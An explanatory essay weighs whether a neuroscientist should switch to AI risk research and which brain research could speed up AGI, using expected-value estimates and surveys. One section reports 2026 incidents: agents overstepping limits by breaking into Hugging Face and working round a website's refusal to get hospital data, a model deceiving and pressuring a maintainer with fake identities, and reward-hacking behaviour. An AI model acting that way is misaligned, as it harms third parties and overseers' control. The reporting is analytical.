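# Should a neuroscientist work on AI risk, and which brain research should be avoided because it speeds up AGI?

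## The two decisions and the terms they need

Neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have traded ideas since the 1940s, and several methods that AI companies now use draw on findings about the brain. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A neuroscientist who takes that fear seriously has two decisions to make. The first is whether to move some or all of their work to AI risk research, which is technical or policy work intended to make such a catastrophe less likely. The second is whether to avoid, delay or withhold brain research that would help others build dangerous systems sooner.

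A computational neuroscientist builds mathematical models of how circuits of neurons process information. One such scientist might run a laboratory of eight people, with a five-year grant to study how the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns to predict what it will sense next. If she moves to AI risk research, she gives up some of that work and perhaps the grant. If she stays, she still has to decide whether to continue this project, because a good account of how the cortex learns might also show an engineer how to build a machine that learns.

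Deciding whether to work on AI risk doesn't settle which brain research to avoid. She could stay in neuroscience and replace the learning project with one on epilepsy. She could also move to an AI safety institute and still speed up AI, since a safety method that makes an image classifier harder to fool also makes it a better product. And a scientist whose findings are of no use to AI developers may still make an excellent safety researcher. The case for moving depends on how much more she would add to safety research than someone else in her place, while the case for holding a finding back depends on how much it would help AI developers and what patients and colleagues would lose without it.

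### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, including research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, describes it in *What's the Problem & Why Work on It Now?* (revised 2024) as an algorithm that can figure things out and get things done roughly as adult humans can and toddlers cannot. He points out that some people born without a cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, live independently and hold jobs. A team that copied the brain's methods could therefore probably leave the cerebellum out.

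Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. People often do something similar when they hear an ambiguous instruction and work out what the speaker wants. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, proposes studying how the brain does this so that engineers can build the ability into AI.

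Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its purpose. Some neuroscientists want that result. Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, quotes a 2023 paper by neuroscientists and computer scientists who call for investment in neuroAI to accelerate AI. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* describes two kinds of research that the word covers. In one, scientists use artificial neural networks as models of the brain, for instance of the visual cortex. In the other, they take ideas from the brain to improve AI. Using AI software to track an animal's movements on video does not usually count as neuroAI, since any science might use AI in that way.

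Spillover is a gain in AI capability that results from research done for another purpose. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied the visual cortex to learn how animals see. Their model of it later inspired the convolutional neural network, which many image-recognition systems now use.

Differential development means advancing risk-reducing knowledge ahead of risk-increasing knowledge. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* applies this idea to the question of whether faster progress in connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections, would make the arrival of superhuman AGI more or less likely to go well. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. If the computational neuroscientist worked out the cortex's learning rule and published it in enough detail for a programmer to implement, the paper could be correct and useful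 to medicine but still hazardous.

### How an AI system could cause a catastrophe

In *If We Succeed* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a well-known account of how an AI system's goals go wrong. Engineers build a system to pursue an objective they specify, but outside the laboratory they cannot specify everything people care about. A capable system will sacrifice whatever the objective omits when doing so helps achieve it. The standard example is a system told to make as many paper clips as possible, which does so at the expense of human health and safety. This can happen without malice or consciousness, as long as the machine is very competent and people cannot state their preferences completely. Today's language models add a further problem because they acquire their goals through training that rewards some outputs over others. A model may learn to pursue whatever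 earns the reward, even where that differs from what its developers intended.

Aligning an AI system with its user's goals does not prevent misuse, because the user may want to cause harm. Russell names cybercrime, surveillance, disinformation, political manipulation and autonomous weapons among the concerns that AI already raised in 2022. An AGI could make the worst cases worse by doing research that a small group of attackers could not do themselves.

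Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or switch off the systems that harm them. Alan Turing told a Manchester audience in 1951 that machines would probably outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Russell links that outcome to badly specified goals, because if people might stop a system from reaching its objective, preventing them helps it reach that objective. A system that can only talk has few ways to prevent people from stopping it. In 2023 a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney told a journalist that it wanted to hack computers, but it had no means of doing so. An AI agent, a system that acts by itself through software or machinery, does have the means. Informed estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and of how soon AGI might come, differ widely.

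### AI in late 2026

AI agents are now ordinary business software. All major US banks use them, in areas including payments and wealth management, Reuters reported in *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The models that run these agents change every few weeks. In *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, bringing the four companies' total for the year to 44. The newest include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November), according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

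Researchers disagree about whether such systems are close to AGI. Byrnes still holds that language models are not AGI, and the announcement of his revised *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* points to large gaps in how they plan and carry out long tasks on their own. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted, an everyday failure of alignment.

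More serious failures came to light from July onward. Experimental OpenAI models escaped the safeguards around a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Carlson (2026) recounts in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* that agents in training or under evaluation also accessed Australia's Medicare statistics service and altered another organisation's database. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI's public list had 19 entries in October, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). In one, a government website refused a model's request for data on hospital beds, and the model kept trying until it found a way round the controls. Its written reasoning included several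 questions about whether this was ethical, but the model carried on. The same article reports a hypothesis from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, that such behaviour arises when a scoring program fails to detect cheating and rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a case that bears more directly on control. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in the summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network, but it created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The Russian technology site AndreyEx reports a later incident in *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный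 сайт* (2026). On 20 October, according to the site, about 40 agents in an outside company's experiment searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research institute, for confidential data.

Industry critics gave a less alarming account. They argued that the companies' poor security explains many of the events, and that we can learn little about how serious the incidents were by counting them. Several of the agents also had instructions to attack something or to retrieve data they could not legitimately get. The cases are evidence that agents cross limits in pursuit of an assigned task, which is the behaviour Russell's argument starts from. They are much weaker evidence that a system would seek lasting power over people. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of the problem, and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

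### Brain research by its distance from AI

A useful measure of a project's distance from AI is the number of steps between its findings and a program that an engineer could write. The scientist's motive does not affect this distance. When colleagues say that neuroscientists are not trying to invent AGI, Byrnes replies that understanding a brain algorithm that matters for AGI is part of inventing brain-like AGI, whether or not the researcher intends it.

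Clinical and cellular work is usually the farthest from AI. A trial of a stroke drug yields no algorithm, and neither do most findings about how a neuron stays alive and stable. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) gives the example of ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical signals. Neurons have overlapping sets of these channels, which keep the cells working as temperature changes. This would help a brain run almost any algorithm. The paper compares such details to the doping of silicon, which a computer chip needs but which doesn't constrain the programs it runs. Some cellular findings do bear on the brain's algorithms. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, seems to learn only from signals available locally, which makes it implausible that the brain uses an exact form of backpropagation, the method by which artificial networks trace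 an error back through their layers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) also raises the possibility that engineers could improve AI by learning from the brain's great variety of cells.

Systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits produce perception, movement and memory, is moderately relevant to building AGI. A model of how a brain area transforms its input might give someone a program, whereas knowing only which area responds to faces does not. The convolutional network came from a model of this kind.

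Research on the cortex's learning algorithms is the brain research closest to AGI, at least on Byrnes's view of what AGI still lacks. He thinks that small companies already have access to enough computing power, or soon will, and that they aren't building AGI mainly because nobody knows the right algorithms. A correct theory of cortical learning could supply them. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives reason to doubt this, because many of AI's recent successes owe little to neuroscience, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is very unlike a brain. If AGI comes from continuing with current methods, even research on cortical learning may hardly change when it arrives.

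Work on reward and motivation circuits is nearly as close, because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, drew a lot from research on animals and brains. It is also the part of neuroscience that studies where goals come from, so a finding could help with alignment as well as capability. Byrnes has built his research programme around that possibility.

Connectomics is hard to classify. A connectome is a wiring diagram, and getting an algorithm out of it takes a great deal more work. But it is also a step toward whole brain emulation, a computer program that would reproduce a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* argues that getting some of the brain's capabilities into a computer is much easier than getting all of them in, so such projects would probably advance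 AI long before they emulated a whole person.

Brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it, mostly borrow from AI. A device that lets a paralysed patient move a cursor uses machine learning to decode the patient's intention, but the decoder explains little about how the brain formed it. The device's recordings could still be useful to someone else studying how the cortex learns. The imagined laboratory, which has a grant to study how the cortex learns to predict, is at the end of this range closest to AI. Its work could speed up AI even if its head has no interest in building it.

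### A call for neuroscientists to pivot

In early February 2025 Mordechai Rorvig published *If Neuroscientists Succeed* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Rorvig, a science journalist and former physicist, had been reporting on the links between brains and AI since 2021. His title echoes Russell's. Russell had asked AI researchers to consider what would happen if they reached their field's goal of general-purpose AI, and to change that goal to provably beneficial AI. Rorvig thinks neuroscientists now need a similar change of direction.

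Neuroscientists build models of the brain to understand it, and Rorvig argues that everyone would see the ethical problem if they could simulate a whole brain. In 2014, researchers at MIT found that artificial networks optimised to recognise objects could explain much of the activity in a macaque's visual cortex as the animal did the same task. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found a similar correspondence between language models and the human brain regions that handle language. Rorvig concludes that such networks are something like simulations of single brain regions. AI companies build the same type of network on a far larger scale and put it inside agents that have no counterpart to the systems that govern emotion, social reasoning and ethics in people. He calls the result "hyperintelligent machine sociopaths". If he is right, neuroscientists know something important about what these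 systems lack, and they ought to make AI safety a major focus.

Rorvig estimates that only "an extreme minority" of the thousands or tens of thousands of people in the field shows any interest in the subject. In interviews with more than 30 neuroscientists, he met nobody who questioned where the progress was heading. He suggests this is because the results are too new, the technical disputes are too absorbing, and early-career scientists fear how peers would react to any large claim. He admits that this is speculation and that he might also be wrong about the evidence.

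One commenter objected to the word "sociopath" because AI companies can truthfully reply that they are not trying to build one. The commenter said they cannot deny trying to build a machine smarter than people without a sound plan for controlling it. Rorvig answered that nobody would accept that excuse from a weapons maker, because what counts is how others use the technology. Another reader found the essay repetitive and far too long, and wanted the subject covered by someone who understands neurobiology rather than someone who just has a feel for it.

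Neither commenter questioned the weakest step, the move from correlation to simulation. A network can predict a brain region's activity without working the way the region does, and Rorvig reports that neuroscientists still argue over whether their models of the visual cortex are good. A model that doesn't match some brain region may still have the ability that region supports in people. Bengio's hypothesis about rewarded cheating doesn't involve the brain, and it accounts for the model that took the hospital data after questioning the ethics of doing so, a case that might seem to fit Rorvig's picture.

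The essay also calls on readers to join the safety discussion, but it doesn't say which research to avoid. Its examples suggest caution about assuming that brain research drives AI. For example, AI researchers built the language model that matched the brain in 2021, and neuroscientists found the resemblance afterwards.

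## What a year of AI risk research is worth compared with a year of neuroscience

Suppose the head of the eight-person cortex laboratory gives one year of her work to AI risk research. A rough formula for the number of lives she can expect to save is:

f × p × (k/N) × L

p is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, L is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and N is the number of researcher-years already spent on preventing it. Her fit, f, compares her output with that of a typical researcher in the field, for whom f is 1. The constant k depends on how well the research works. If doubling the total amount of work removes a fraction r of the risk, then k = r/ln 2, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69.

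Dividing by N allows for diminishing returns. Researchers tend to take up the most promising problems early, so the ten-thousandth year of work usually achieves less than the hundredth. A common way to model this is to assume that every doubling of the work brings the same gain, which economists call logarithmic returns. If going from 5,000 to 10,000 researcher-years removes a tenth of the risk, removing the same amount again takes another 10,000 researcher-years, and after that 20,000. One year added to N is 1/(N ln 2) of a doubling, so it removes r/(N ln 2) of the risk, which is k/N. With r at 10% and N at 5,000, the next researcher-year removes about 2.9 parts in 100,000 of the risk. The five-thousandth additional researcher-year removes half as much, and all 5,000 together remove 10%.

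The assumption would fail if partial solutions were worthless until the whole problem was solved. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now*, Byrnes gives a reason to think they do have value. Control rods made nuclear reactors much safer, though still not safe, and later designs that shut themselves down reduced the risk further. He expects alignment to improve step by step too.

With p = 5%, r = 10%, N = 5,000, L = 8 billion and f = 1, one year of work saves about 11,500 expected lives. These inputs, like those in every later calculation, are illustrative. The neuroscientist would almost certainly save nobody, since her year has about a 1 in 690,000 chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people. Some philosophers doubt that expected value is a good guide when the chance of success is so small. With p = 0.4%, r = 1% and f = 0.3, the result falls to about 28 lives.

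L covers only people alive today, so a neuroscientist who gives future generations no weight can still use this calculation. Many other arguments for working on AI risk appeal to the enormous number of people who would never be born. L should be lower for a later catastrophe. If it came in 2070, a large share of today's population would already have died of something else, which might halve L.

### The same calculation for neuroscience

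For neuroscience, the burden of neurological disease takes the place of p × L:

f × (k/N) × B × T

B is the yearly burden of nervous-system conditions, T is the number of years for which a finding reduces it, and f, k and N now describe neuroscience. The Global Burden of Disease study estimated B for 2021 at 443 million disability-adjusted life years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A person who died in an AI catastrophe would lose roughly 40 years on average, so B is equivalent to about 11 million lives.

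There is no census of neuroscientists, but the Society for Neuroscience has tens of thousands of members, and many brain researchers don't belong to it. If 100,000 people have worked in the field for the past 20 years, N is 2 million. Suppose also that doubling all this work would cut the burden by 10% and that a finding keeps its value for 30 years. A typical neuroscientist's year is then worth about 24 lives.

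That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Stroke and brain injury at birth make up a large part of the burden, and blood-pressure pills and better obstetric care may reduce that part more than any discovery in neuroscience. But the total leaves out depression, schizophrenia and other mental disorders, which the study counts separately, and the value of understanding the brain for its own sake. A few scientists also achieve far more than a typical one. The head of the cortex laboratory probably falls below 24 on this measure, because her work is a long way from any treatment.

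With the inputs favourable to AI risk research, a year in either field is worth the same when p is about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. With the unfavourable inputs, r at 1% and f at 0.3, the two are equal when p is about 0.35%. A neuroscientist who accepts the favourable values would therefore have to be almost certain that AI is safe to prefer staying in neuroscience. If she accepts the unfavourable values, she would only have to be moderately sceptical of the risk.

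### How likely a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It carried out the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of answers to a survey from the same month ranged from 1% to 25%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

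About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and it analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. It found the researchers through papers at leading conferences and in a journal, and thinks this method included too few people from the most advanced AI companies, which now publish less. Its question also covers outcomes in which people lose power but stay alive, so the median answer of 10% is not an estimate of the chance that all 8 billion people die.

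Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey framed its question about extinction. Another study that Portfolio mentions gives that complaint some support. More than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. But a researcher can put extinction at 10% and still worry more from day to day about deepfakes. In the later round of the AI Impacts survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

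The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with very good records of predicting world events) and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their forecasts from May and June of whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe would count if it killed just over 800 million people, far fewer than the world's 8 billion.

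A separate project brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. With the other inputs kept at their favourable values, the formula gives about 46,000 lives for the concerned group and 280 for the sceptics. Both are well above 24, so even the sceptics' p favours neuroscience only if r or f is low too.

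On the institute's panel, the superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the experts gave 62%. Forecasters disagree mainly about whether a serious harm would grow into an enormous one. Some of the panel expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Two estimates date from after the summer's incidents. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews, a technology news site, over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next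 decade above 10%. Hubinger knows the systems unusually well, but people who already feared the risk are more likely to take a job like his. A neuroscientist with no strong view of her own could reasonably start from 2% and check whether she would make the same decision at 0.12%.

### How much safety work there is, and what it achieves

*Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, estimates that the field had about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy in 2025, and was growing by about 25% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, it would have accumulated about 5,500 researcher-years by the end of 2025, close to the 5,000 in the worked example. The page's count of people includes only organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. The page also cites the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose estimate of "several thousand people" includes staff at AI companies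 and universities. With 4,000 people and the same growth, the total N is about 20,000 researcher-years, and a year of work is worth about a quarter as much as in the worked example.

The evidence about r is much weaker. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from June, provides some indirect evidence. It surveyed 272 international experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carries on as usual, but only five if companies and governments take pragmatic measures, so they evidently think precautions work. However, $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a company can take many precautions without new research.

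People who work on alignment are less encouraging. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and isn't clearly on track to develop one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reports. This could mean that the problem is too hard for an extra researcher to make a difference, or that most of the useful discoveries are still to come.

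Past results don't settle it either. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the safety field was growing quickly. But AI was also advancing quickly, and nobody knows how high the estimate would have gone without the safety work. A range of 1% to 10% for r is a guess, and a neuroscientist could defend a number outside it.

The table shows the two calculations above and one in between. The last column gives the probability of catastrophe at which a year of AI risk research equals a year of neuroscience worth 24 lives.

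| Illustrative inputs | p | r | N | f | Expected lives per year | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to moving | 5% | 10% | 5,000 | 1 | 11,500 | 0.01% |
| Middle | 2% | 3% | 20,000 | 0.5 | 170 | 0.28% |
| Unfavourable to moving | 0.4% | 1% | 5,000 | 0.3 | 28 | 0.35% |

### What the sceptics would change

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that evolution gave social animals a drive to dominate one another, and that a machine can be intelligent without it. If he is right, p is much lower. But Russell's argument about badly specified goals doesn't depend on such a drive.

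LeCun also argues that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get their information through AI (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Other sceptics in the same report warn that talk of doom could produce rules that favour the largest companies. On this view, some policy work on AI risk would do harm, and the neuroscientist would have to count its effects as negative.

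The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that today's machine learning will lead to AGI. *What's the problem & Why work on it now* compares his position to saying that nobody reaches the moon by climbing a tree. Byrnes shares the doubt about current models, but he replies that if neural networks can't do something important, somebody will connect them to a component that can. He also argues that language models aren't the only AI worth worrying about, since another kind of AGI could kill everyone in 2045. So Marcus's argument mostly changes when AGI can be expected, and it lowers p only to the extent that the delay gives people time to prepare.

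His view is fairly common. Over half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI needs a technological breakthrough, though Alliancy notes that some believed it already exists. If the breakthrough turns out to be something the brain does, neuroscientists would be more useful to AI safety, but some of their papers would also be more dangerous.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think of AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide talk on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it and from the slow spread of those products. He points to a big gap between models and products. If that gap persists, institutions have years to adapt, and p falls.

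Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep AI safe without aligning it, through controls such as restricting its permissions and monitoring what it does. If they are right, r is lower for alignment research and higher for computer security. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that control is enough in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But in Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, members of both camps agree that AI is mostly a normal tool until strong AGI exists, and that it will still fail at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

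Slow adoption gives little protection against a system that escapes before anyone sells it, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better control would have prevented the break-in. It therefore also strengthens the argument for security work, which a neuroscientist is unlikely to be good at.

None of these arguments includes a probability. Under the favourable inputs, a sceptic would have to put p as low as 1 in 10,000 to justify staying in neuroscience, and doubts about language models or the speed of adoption are hardly strong enough for that. They might be strong enough under the middle or unfavourable inputs.

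### Who would do the work otherwise

The formula doesn't account for replaceability. It includes everything the neuroscientist does in her new job, though someone else might have done most of it. Suppose a safety institute would otherwise have hired a person with a fit of 0.8. If her own fit is 1, hiring her adds only 0.2, which lowers the estimate from 11,500 expected lives to 2,300.

The rejected candidate may, however, take another safety job and displace somebody else, who then looks for a third. The cortex scientist deserves nearly full credit for her work if this chain ends with an organisation filling a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. If someone gives up on AI safety instead, she deserves credit only for what she adds beyond what that person would have done. According to Longterm Wiki, the field's key bottleneck is a training pipeline that focuses too heavily on producing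 researchers. She already runs a laboratory, so she might be harder to replace as a team leader than as an individual researcher.

Neuroscience also loses less when a neuroscientist leaves because others can replace her. Her university will advertise the post and probably attract strong applicants, and the funder can give the money to another laboratory. The field loses the difference between her work and her successor's, along with any project that only she could finish.

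People who share the aim of reducing AI risk should also consider comparative advantage. Suppose two colleagues would be equally good at safety research, but one could easily hand over her project, while the other is the only person able to complete a promising dementia trial. The first should move to safety research, even if the second would enjoy it more.

Retraining lowers average fit most for people near the end of their careers. Someone who works at a fit of 0.2 for two years and at 1 afterwards averages 0.92 over twenty years but 0.68 over five. A neuroscientist who retrains might also never find a job in AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki, 37% of the people who took a 2022 course from BlueDot, a training organisation, work full-time in the field, and each career change costs $5,000 to $40,000 depending on the programme. A neuroscientist who is merely curious may have lower odds,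 because those people had chosen to take a course on the subject.

She doesn't have to switch to AI risk research full time. One person's year is so small compared with N that returns barely diminish over it, so the formula values half a year at about half as much as a full year. In practice, part-time work probably achieves less than that, because keeping up with a fast-moving field takes someone who works in it two days a week about as much time as it takes a full-time researcher.

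A six-month trial would also help her estimate her fit, f. Giving up half a year of neuroscience means saving about 12 fewer lives, on the figures above. Under the middle inputs, a researcher with a fit of 1 saves about 350 lives a year. If the trial has a one in ten chance of leading to ten such years, it is worth about 320 lives, even after subtracting the neuroscience she would then give up. Six months is too short to show how good she could become, but long enough to find out whether she can understand the problems and wants to spend years on them.

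### Three neuroscientists

A dementia biologist who studies how proteins clump in dying neurons has skills that transfer poorly to machine learning. If her fit for technical safety work is 0.05 and she is three times as productive as a typical neuroscientist, then under the middle inputs she saves 17 lives a year in AI safety and 72 in neuroscience, so she should stay. Under the favourable inputs the safety figure rises to nearly 600, so her choice depends on the disputed values of p and r. She might fit better in work on misuse, where evaluators need people who can tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. About seven in ten of the AI Impacts respondents were seriously concerned about AI helping dangerous groups get tools such as engineered viruses.

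A theorist who models reinforcement learning in the brain already knows much of the mathematics used in AI risk research. At a fit of 2, she would save about 690 lives a year there under the middle inputs, while her current work probably does little for patients. That work is also among the brain research closest to AGI, so leaving it may remove a source of harm. Moving looks right for her across most of the range, but the same mathematics would also make her valuable to a team building more capable models.

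A postdoc's fit is less certain, but he has much less to lose. His contract will end soon, several other people would gladly take his next one, and two years of retraining are a small part of a thirty-year career. Going back is harder for him than for a professor on sabbatical, because hiring committees notice a gap in publications. He could try a safety project between contracts, or write up his last neuroscience results while he works on one.

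### When to move

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 the answer was 2061. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098, and that the group can't fully explain the difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. Both groups give that assumption an 80% chance. The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. All three groups surveyed gave medians between 3 and 4 hours for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. A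 preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

An early AGI would reduce the value of much of today's neuroscience. Suppose a discovery takes 15 years to become a treatment, and an AI system would otherwise deliver the same treatment in 20. The discovery then helps patients for five extra years instead of thirty, and the value of a year of research falls from 24 lives to 4. Projects that depend on the passage of time would lose less of their value. For example, an AI in 2046 could analyse twenty years of scans from a group of ageing patients only if someone starts following them today.

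AI might do much of the safety research as well. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. If they are right, human work on alignment today is also worth less than the formula implies. Work that has to come earlier, such as finding ways to check whether an AI system's safety research is honest and correct, would keep its value.

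If AGI is only three years away, someone who needs two years of retraining has one year left to contribute. In that case, the theorist should move now, while the dementia biologist has even more reason to stay or to choose a job she can do immediately. If AGI is decades away, there is a case for waiting. *What's the problem & Why work on it now* acknowledges that safety research will be easier when people know more about what AGI looks like, and easier still when they have its code to test. Byrnes still wants people to start early, because he thinks that knowing even a vague solution ten or twenty years ahead would be a great help. Enrico Fermi, for example, worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction before he built the first reactor.

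If the safety field keeps growing by 25% a year, so does N in the formula, and each year of delay makes her future work worth about a fifth less. Waiting is worthwhile only if her productivity grows by more than 25% a year. A doctoral student learning machine learning from scratch may well improve that fast, but an established theorist probably won't.

### When a safety job speeds up AGI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, owes much to researchers who wanted to make AI safer. AI companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. A neuroscientist has to allow for effects like this by subtracting a term:

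p × L × (f × k/N − g)

Here g is the fraction by which spillover from a year of her work raises the risk. The job does net harm if g is above about 1 in 35,000 under the favourable inputs, or about 1 in 900,000 under the middle inputs. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so whether the job does net good or net harm is a matter of judgement about the particular job, including how much harm an earlier AGI would do.

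The question is hardest at AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Marks, who still works at Anthropic, gave a similar explanation for why companies keep building, and also cited commercial pressure. An employee who accepts this argument about rivals can use it to justify almost any work that helps the company stay ahead, and so can employees at a rival company.

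There are good reasons to take such a job anyway. Company researchers can study unreleased models and put a safety method into use without having to persuade an outside firm. They can also press for restraint together, as they did in July, when more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including senior researchers, called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. Coxon worked on training models, so his resignation is better evidence about the race than about what safety teams achieve.

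Company executives say that safety and capability aren't inherently in conflict, because their more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it also means that a successful alignment method can make a product more commercially valuable. Before accepting a post, the reinforcement-learning theorist could ask whether the company would want her results even if it had no interest in safety. It certainly would if she were designing rewards that make agents finish longer tasks. Testing whether agents deceive their supervisors probably advances capabilities less, and she could do some of that work at an independent institute. That might be the better choice even if the job suited her slightly less, because a small boost to capabilities can outweigh the whole benefit of her year's work.

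## Whether expected value should settle the choice

A neuroscientist could accept every input that favours AI risk research and still decide not to switch to it. Under those inputs, a year of her work has only about a 1 in 690,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Someone who always maximises expected value would compare 11,500 expected lives with 24 and switch. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person has to choose this way, especially when nearly all the value depends on something very unlikely.

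### Tiny probabilities

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward tomorrow. Pascal always maximises expected value, and he values each extra day of happy life as much as the last, without limit. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one.

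If Pascal gives the mugger's promise any probability above zero, the mugger can promise a prize large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Fanaticism is philosophers' name for the general principle that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure good.

The philosopher Bradley Monton rejects expected value maximization. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he proposes that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) lists several thresholds for "very small". The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's own threshold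 is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing fifty tails in a row. The neuroscientist should ignore her chance of averting a catastrophe if she uses Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, but count it if she uses Monton's, even under the unfavourable inputs, where it is about 1 in 290 million. Monton also thinks that people may set their own thresholds, within reason.

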